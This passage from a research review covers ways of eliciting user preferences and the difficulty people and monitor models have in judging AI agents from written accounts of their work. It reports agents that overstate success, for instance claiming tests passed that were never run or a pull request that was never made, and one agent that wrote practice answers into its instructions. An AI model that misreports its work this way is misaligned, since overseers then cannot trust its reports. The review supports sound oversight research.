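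The averages for users are also generous because they count only each person's best phrase, judged by worst-group accuracy after retraining. In normal use, the system would pick the phrase with the highest score in step 4, which was often a different one. On the portraits, "men" was by far the most common top-scoring phrase, but the phrases that led to the best retrained models included "glasses", "smiles" and "white backgrounds". These have no obvious connection with blond men, so some of the improvement may come from the retraining method and not from an accurate description. A comparison with irrelevant phrases would help to settle this.

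Lee and colleagues also used the system themselves on ImageNet, a large, widely studied image collection. They found 31 groups of images on which a standard model did badly, such as sliding doors on cars, which were rare among the training images of sliding doors. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Part of the gain could be chance, because they looked for the groups in the same validation set they used for testing, and any model that differs from the original will correctly classify some images that the original got wrong.

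Automatically generated phrases did worse. For errors on bighorn sheep, an existing program proposed "goat", which does little to explain why the model failed, whereas the researchers wrote "rocky hillside". In the groups of images that the program's top keywords picked out, the original model already got 45.2% right on average, and retraining on those keywords lowered this to 44.3%. However, the researchers had seen suggested keywords from a similar program before writing their own phrases. It may work best to have a system suggest descriptions and a person choose or rewrite them.

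The user study didn't include a group that spent the same few minutes labelling more images, so it can't show whether writing phrases is a better use of time than labelling. Users also struggled when they couldn't see an obvious visual pattern, and some wrote phrases that were too general to help. For the email assistant, the method would work best once the user had labelled enough actions to reveal a pattern. She could then look at the assistant's mistakes, type "goes to a client", and see at once how many of them the phrase covers.

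### Asking about a result instead of a rule

Clarify works only if the user can put the problem into words. Sometimes she can't read the system's competing hypotheses, for example when they are programs, but she may still be able to say what the right program should produce.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, tested this idea with database queries. Their system, APEL, starts with a question in English and has to find the query, written in the database language SQL, that answers it:

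1. Codex, an early language model for code, writes many possible queries. The system merges those that behave alike and keeps up to 16, with a probability for each based on how often it appeared.
2. The system generates large random databases and repeatedly deletes records, looking for a small database on which the likely queries give different results. It uses expected information gain to compare databases and allows at most 30 records.
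3. A person sees the English question, the small database and up to six possible results, and picks the right one or "none of the above".
4. The system raises the probability of queries that produce the chosen result. It asks up to three questions, and stops early if one query reaches a probability above 0.9.

In one example, a person asks in English for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns every name on both lists. Even an expert might miss the error. The system can reveal it with a tiny database in which Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat. The faulty query returns "Alice", and anyone can see that no student called Alice has both pets.

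The system allows for mistakes by lowering the probability of the rejected queries without deleting them. Suppose it gives the faulty query a probability of 60% and the correct one 40%. Suppose also that people pick the right one of three options 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If the annotator picks the right result, the correct query's probability becomes

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84.

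Eleven university students with no SQL experience used APEL on 240 English questions. An average of 2.5 students worked on each question, and the databases they saw had about eight records. The table shows how often each method found the right query.

| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | Students using APEL | Original experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% |
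| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% |

Individual students chose the right result only 72% of the time, so it was important to combine their answers with each other and with Codex's guesses. The tie with the experts needs some caution because two of the researchers made the answer key using APEL themselves, correcting 61 of the 240 expert queries. Errors that APEL is good at exposing were therefore more likely to count against the experts, though the main author of the original dataset agreed with the corrections.

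Some of those corrections show that a concrete case can reveal preferences people wouldn't think to state. For the question "Who is the youngest person?", the experts had written a query that returned one name. When two people in a small database were tied for youngest, annotators wanted both names. Few people would mention ties when asking the question.

APEL can't find a query that Codex never proposed. For 12% of the English questions, none of the candidates was right, so accuracy couldn't exceed 88% however well people answered. Students complained that the work was boring and sometimes required awkward arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether training a model on the chosen queries would improve it.

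A system could instead explain each candidate query in ordinary language and ask which one is right. Zhong and colleagues think this is unrealistic for complex queries, because untrained people can't be expected to recognise the right one from a paraphrase. Their experiment didn't test this claim, since it had no group that read explanations.

The pet example makes their argument plausible. A loose paraphrase of either query would be "the first names of students with a cat and a dog". A more exact one for the faulty query would be "first names shared by a cat owner and a dog owner". A careful reader could reject that description, but a hurried one might accept it. But an explanation covers the whole query, whereas the small database tests only where the candidates differ. If all 16 share a mistake, a database chosen to separate them may not expose it. Showing an explanation alongside a test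 case could help with both problems.

### Writing new examples

APEL's small databases are invented, and some early versions confused people because they looked unnatural. Any system that writes its own examples faces this problem, but it can also create exactly the case it needs labelled, even if the collection contains nothing like it.

In theory, made-up examples can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose an email assistant gives each message a sensitivity score from 0 to 1, and the user approves everything below some cutoff. The assistant can ask about a message in the middle of the range, then one in the middle of the half that contains the cutoff, and keep halving. Seven correct answers narrow the cutoff to a range of 1/128, or less than 1%. With only one score, real messages work just as well if there are enough of them.

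This changes when two features matter. For example, messages could be plotted by sensitivity and by how well the user knows the recipient, with a straight line between the acceptable and unacceptable ones. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares how many labels a system needs to reduce its error rate to ε. The number grows in proportion to ln(1/ε) if the system can invent items, but in the worst case it grows in proportion to 1/ε if the system can ask only about existing ones. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% then takes about one and a half times as many labels with invented items, but about ten times as many with existing ones.

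The worst case is when the existing messages lie along a curve. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the labels of the others don't reveal which one the user would reject. With 100 messages, the assistant might have to ask about nearly all of them. Invented messages can lie away from the curve, where a few answers show roughly where the line runs. For example, if three messages are acceptable, a straight line can't exclude any message inside the triangle they form. Real emails are unlikely to lie exactly along a curve, so inventing messages may usually save fewer questions than this.

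For some rules, inventing examples doesn't help much. If the user accepts only messages sent within a short period each day, the assistant may need to try many examples, real or invented, to find that period, while the user could give the times in one sentence. Wang and Dughmi also construct a set of rules for which two well-chosen labelled examples are always enough to identify the right labels for any sample, but a system that has to find its own examples needs far more. This suggests that a system should let a person who knows her rule volunteer an explanation or an example as well as answer questions.

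It is still unclear which kinds of rule allow the large saving. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that it depends on whether a fixed number of questions can always halve the number of labellings still possible.

*Why unnatural examples are a problem.* All of these results assume that every answer is correct. In the search for the sensitivity cutoff, a user who answers each question wrongly 10% of the time has only a 48% chance of getting all seven right, and one early mistake can send the rest of the search in the wrong direction. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to 82% but requires 21 questions. This works only if the mistakes are independent. If an invented message is confusing, the user may misread it the same way each time, or she may guess, which gives no information.

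*Textual Membership Queries* (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018) describes an early experiment by Baum and Lang in 1992, in which a program blended images of two handwritten digits and asked people to identify the result. The blends were often unrecognisable. The most informative examples for a program lie near the boundary between two classes, where an artificial blend may belong to neither.

Many older text classifiers recorded which words a sentence contained but not their order, so "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" got the same representation. Even if such a classifier could identify the most informative combination of words, it couldn't turn those words back into a sentence.

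Zarecki and Markovitch avoided this by editing real sentences. Their system started with ten labelled sentences and replaced nouns, verbs or adjectives with related words, keeping only changes that preserved the grammatical structure. A search then combined several changes to find sentences the classifier was unsure about. In each round, the system generated 20 sentences and asked for labels for five.

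They tested this on five collections, covering sentiment, hate speech and whether a sentence was subjective. Classifiers trained on sentences from the guided search generally did better than those trained on random edits. They also generally did significantly better than those trained on sentences with words replaced only by synonyms. On some collections, the invented sentences were about as useful as additional real ones.

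However, the researchers used classifiers instead of people to label the sentences. These classifiers were 86 to 95% accurate on real text. A classifier labels any string of words, even one that would baffle a person, so the experiment couldn't measure how much harder unnatural sentences would be for people to label. The classifiers may also have been less accurate on edited text than on the real sentences they had learned from. The researchers did leave out a text generator trained on only ten sentences, because it produced strings such as "x this film."

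Current language models can write fluent examples, as GPT-4 did for OPEN's questions about articles, but a fluent invented email can still be unnatural. It might mention a client the user doesn't have or a thread that doesn't exist. She would then have to imagine the missing context, and her answer might depend more on what she imagined than on the feature the question was meant to test.

Editing a real message could keep more of that context. After the user approves a forward to a manager, the assistant could show her the same message addressed to one of her clients and ask if she would still approve. If she says no, the recipient is very likely the reason. The change still has to make sense. A manager's sales report sent to a client may look like a mistake, and she might reject it for that reason alone.

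## How well can an overseer judge an AI agent from a written account of what it did?

People who review an AI agent's work through written accounts miss many of its mistakes and often feel sure there are none. In the most direct experiment, reviewers accepted a wrong answer in 11 of 24 cases, and the number was the same with a redesigned display. But the studies are small, and in most of them people could see at least some of the agent's output too, so we can't attribute every missed error to the written account.

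An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening web pages, editing files and running commands. Its overseer, the person who judges whether its behaviour is acceptable, can consult the trace, a record of each step with its result and the agent's own commentary. Traces are long, so most overseers settle for a summary. The records of 100 coding sessions used in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 54,000 tokens, which is roughly 40,000 words of English, or nearly three hours of reading.

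The agent usually writes that summary itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that research on trust in automation assumed a display that engineers had designed. When the same model does the work and reports on it, one mistaken belief can cause errors in both. If the email assistant has confused a client with a colleague, it will forward the message to the client and then report that it told a colleague.

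### Three faults in an account

Suppose the assistant spends an hour on its user's inbox, takes 60 actions, and reports: "Sent Priya's repair note to the landlord and confirmed that he received it."

The report compresses the trace by leaving out nearly all of the 60 actions. These may include forwarding a message to a client, which the user would have rejected. The trace still records the forward, so a user with enough time and suspicion could find it.

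An unstated assumption is harder to find. For example, if the address book lists two landlords and the assistant picked the first, the trace shows the address it used but may not show that there was another.

Finally, the statement could be false. If the assistant never checked for a reply, it didn't confirm anything. To find this out, the user needs a record that the assistant didn't write, such as the log of commands it ran.

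### How much agents leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final reports with their logs in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. They used a language model to split each report into claims, then matched each claim to at most one logged action. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the logged actions.

That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Because each claim could match only one action, four accurate claims would cover 7% of such a session. A second test has the same problem. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied. Compared with the log, these lists had an average F1 of 0.20 and a median of 0.14, while a correct list of four actions out of 59 would score 0.13. Both tests mainly measure how brief the reports are, and a brief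 report can still mention everything that matters.

How much a report leaves out also gives the overseer almost no warning that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions, after adjusting for the length of the session and the report.

A more worrying result concerns agents that departed from their plans. The researchers sorted the steps in each plan, log and report into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated the share of the report's steps that appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits it, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps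 are in the plan and one is in the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Across 2,327 sessions the median score was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Some of this correlation could come from sorting errors, because the researchers sorted plans and reports by their wording but logged actions by tool and command. If they put a logged action in the wrong category, the agent would seem to have departed from its plan, and its report would seem to match the plan better than the log. They controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that wouldn't remove this error.

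### When the report is false

The researchers also checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action in the log for 63. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had searched the text of the test files without running them. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge code, but had only looked at existing records. These statements may have been unintentional errors, since a model can lose track of which steps it completed.

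The 63 claims can't show how often agents in general make unsupported claims, because the researchers chose the sample to include a mix of verdicts from a language model. That model estimated that 35.3% of all claims lacked support, but it agreed poorly with the hand checks and tended to err in the agents' favor. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from its estimate.

Agents' false reports tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that build or improve other agents with records of their work. All nine reports that conflicted with the record claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record, though with so few reports the true rate of conflict could still be as high as about 13%. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program worked on both development cases,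 but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An overseer can reasonably trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success.

It is less clear how often false reports occur. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found (not 22.58% of the sessions). *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines 339 claims from cases in which a user challenged the agent and it acknowledged the mistake. The acknowledgment is good evidence that the claims were wrong, but the method misses false claims that no user challenged, which are the ones that get past an overseer.

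An agent can also repeat another agent's false report. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (agents it delegates work to) without verifying them.

### Reviewing an agent that browses the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

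In the first, people used the standard display, which shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two people noticed.

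In another task, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed it. Most participants found the display wordy and repetitive. Several changed their goals as results came in, which is another example of criteria drift.

For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A cited summary linked phrases to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether each was met, and what the agent had assumed.

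| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one properly. But the specification may have done best partly because its tasks were easier, since each display had its own tasks. The difference between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23.

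The third study linked the specification to the full trace and compared this combination with the standard display on balanced sets of tasks. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages and average ratings.

| | Standard display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
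| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the redesign than with the standard display. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher with the redesign, 77% against 73%, only because two people using the standard display rejected correct answers. The time saving and the rise in confidence are both uncertain, since the confidence interval for the time saving includes zero and the one for the rise in confidence barely excludes it.

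The green ticks beside completed requirements may have reassured people too much. They were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. Participants could also search the web and repeat the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use, and this may have reduced the difference between the displays.

### Checks that could not find the defect

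Seeing the agent's actual output isn't enough if people don't know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They could read the requirements, inspect and run the code, and question the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the supplied checks. Participants were told in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions.

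In one task, the code had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, asking the agent to "check the code", or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero but the code would return the full charge.

Participants' work on 71 tasks with a silent defect shows where their reviews went wrong.

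| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted check, for a total of 28 out of 71 (39%). The biggest drop was from the cases where people did any extra checking to those where they checked something relevant. In five cases, people saw the evidence of the defect but misread it.

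People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. They also spent almost twice as long on the tasks they got right.

After seeing their results for the first three tasks, people fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, mainly because they checked more relevant things and better interpreted what they found. Seeing an obvious failure may help for less time. When a silent defect came immediately after a task that visibly failed, people fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, but those 11 tasks came from only six people.

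The tasks were short exercises with planted defects, and success ranged from 8% on one to 75% on another, so the overall rate is weak evidence about ordinary programming. But developers do sometimes rely on passing tests at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes several shortcuts, including treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct.

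### Better displays of the trace

If summaries leave too much out, a clearer display of the trace might help. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built one, *AgentGUI*, that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and timing. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one trace in AgentGUI and about another in an existing dashboard. They got 93% right with AgentGUI, averaging 90 seconds per question, and 80% right with the dashboard, averaging 145 seconds.

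The accuracy result depends a good deal on one person, who scored 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%. To test significance, the researchers calculated the average difference for all 256 ways of swapping the two display labels within participants. Eight gave a difference at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.031. This is reasonable evidence that these eight people did better with AgentGUI on these traces. The participants were similar to one another, as the researchers acknowledge, so a more varied group might respond differently.

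The questions also asked for facts, such as how long a step took or which files the agent wrote, and participants got guidance on where to look. An overseer, however, has to find a problem without knowing it exists. One of the four traces would have been a good test of this. The agent had written the answers to practice questions into its final instructions, against the rules of the task, and its score fell from 100% in practice to 42% on the real test. The study didn't measure whether people would notice this and object.

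Two other displays had similar results. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered 95% of questions about agent traces correctly with a visual display and 76% with the original logs. Some of these questions asked them to locate an error or find its cause, which is closer to oversight, but there were only ten questions. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people understood what the agent had done better with a diagram of its workflow than with an ordinary chat. Yet on one task only two of six people who used the diagram identified the error, while nobody who used the chat did.

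Samples this small can show that a problem occurs, or that a display makes a large difference for the people tested, but not that a display has no effect. Even if all 48 judgements per display were independent, the third Magentic-UI study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if accuracy rose from 73% to about 94%. To have the same chance of detecting the actual difference of four points, it would have needed about 1,700 judgements per display.

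People can disagree about what an agent did even after reading its full trace. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people read 40 traces and independently judged whether the agents had really verified their work. Their agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.29. An overseer who relies on a one-line claim of verification has much less evidence than these readers had.

### Linking an account to evidence

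A system can attach the relevant part of the trace to each statement instead of displaying everything. *LEDGER* (2026) does this with a graph that connects an agent's claims to the actions and files behind them, and *HANSEL* (2026) gives users interactive evidence for checking a web agent's work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest treating two kinds of claim differently. "I edited the file" needs a link to the edit, and "all tests pass" needs a link to the test run. If the agent never ran the tests, the reader would see that the link is missing.

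Sun and colleagues start with decisions instead of claims. Their system looks for choices that the user should check, such as an agent's switch from counting only exact answers as correct to accepting answers with a similar meaning:

1. A program divides the record into numbered pieces, each containing either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result.
2. It groups the pieces into activities, each with the user's request, the agent's actions and its response.
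3. It arranges the activities by task and marks which task is current.
4. A language model, called the monitor, reads this arrangement, names a decision that the user should check, and cites the pieces that support its finding.

The first three steps don't use a language model, so the agent under review doesn't write or reorganise the evidence. It did write some of the paragraphs, but the overseer can check them against the tool results.

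The researchers tested eight monitors on 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to one of the agent's decisions, and gave them only what came before the objection. All eight were more likely to cite at least one piece of evidence from a human-checked reference list when they had the arranged record instead of the original. The share of sessions in which they did so rose from 55% to 61% for the best monitors and from 34% to 37% for the weakest.

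Language models also did worse with longer records. When given the original records, three of the monitors found listed evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

Sun and colleagues also added the system to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on documented problems. In one, the plan mentioned two measures of success without saying which took priority, so the agent asked the user, who chose accuracy. In another, the agent disclosed that its tests of an online service used stored replies and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed all five problems with the system and none without it. These cases show that the method can work, but the researchers chose tasks that contained problems. They also didn't test whether people make better decisions when they get these questions.

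Evidence can reassure people without helping them judge an answer. In the second Magentic-UI study, some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display showed supporting evidence, and others didn't open all of the screenshots. A link lets an overseer check a statement, but she still has to open it and judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

### When the overseer is a language model

Because people can't read everything, some organisations have one language model check another's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how written accounts affect these checks. It used five language models as subjects, so the results don't show how a human overseer would respond.

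Each model decided whether to accept a restaurant recommendation that had to meet several criteria. It saw the candidate restaurants and excerpts from customer reviews, always including the one that would show if the recommendation was wrong. For each recommendation, the researchers kept the candidates and the content of the excerpts the same, but varied how detailed an account the model saw of how the recommender had made its choice, and whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. The most detailed account included a claim that the recommender had rechecked one criterion. This claim was false when the recommendation was wrong. The study produced 4,551 usable judgements on 19 tasks. The table shows the results when the excerpts didn't name the restaurant.

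| Account of the work | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Brief | 99% | 50% |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% |
| Detailed, with an extra claim of checking | 100% | 60% |

The accounts made the models reject more good work but didn't trick them into accepting errors. Chen and colleagues analyse this with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a judge distinguishes good work from bad and how readily it rejects work. As the accounts grew longer, the models' ability to distinguish good work from bad barely changed, but they rejected work more readily. However, the models caught nearly every error in all conditions, so the test can't show whether a persuasive account would hide a subtler error.

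The models made mistaken rejections partly because they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, which was the reason they gave for about 60% of them. Naming the restaurant in each excerpt eliminated that reason and reduced mistaken rejections, but three of the five models still made more of them when the accounts were longer. For example, with the restaurants named, Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 25% of correct recommendations when given no account and 65% when given the most elaborate one. The models sometimes treated a criterion as failed because no review confirmed it.

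The other two, both Claude Opus models, changed much less. Because the five models differed in size, developer and training, the study's results don't isolate the cause. Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence also averaged about 94 out of 100 when it rejected a correct recommendation and about 95 when it accepted one, so nobody could use it to identify the mistakes.

Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, a detailed account would prevent about seven missed errors and cause 105 more mistaken rejections. A missed error would have to be about 15 times as harmful as a mistaken rejection to justify the detailed account. If a language model screened the email assistant's forwards and sent the rejected ones to the user, a longer account could lead it to send her many messages she would have approved.

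### What a well-chosen question can do

Despite these failures, people need some kind of written account. The user can't spend an hour checking an hour of the assistant's work, and *HANSEL* notes that the details of an agent's run can overwhelm people who aren't developers. The 40,000-word record of a coding session may contain one choice that the user would object to, and she would spend most of her time reading about steps she doesn't care about.

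A question about that one choice could direct her attention better than the full record, as Xing's model of limited attention would predict. The first Magentic-UI study gives a small example. Two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington, one because the agent raised the matter and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants in that study liked clarifying questions and wanted more of them, and people in the later studies found the lists of assumptions useful.

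The same approach might help with the silent defects in the Python tasks. In 23 of the 71 tasks, people made only general checks that weren't specific to the requirements. With a question like "The code ignores refunds. Is that what you want?", they would have known exactly what to consider. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test such questions, but they suggest that future systems point out untested requirements.

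Somebody has to notice a choice before asking the user about it. An agent that wrongly assumes there is only one landlord won't ask which one the user meant. A separate monitor may notice, but the best monitors in Sun and colleagues' test missed the listed evidence in more than a third of sessions. Even a simple task involves dozens of small choices, so asking about too many of them would recreate the work the user wanted to avoid.

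No study here has compared people who answer questions about specific decisions with people who spend the same time reading the trace. A fair test would include sessions in which the monitor asks about the wrong decision. A user who answers one sensible question about the landlord's address may assume that the assistant has no other questions and never look for the message it forwarded to a client.
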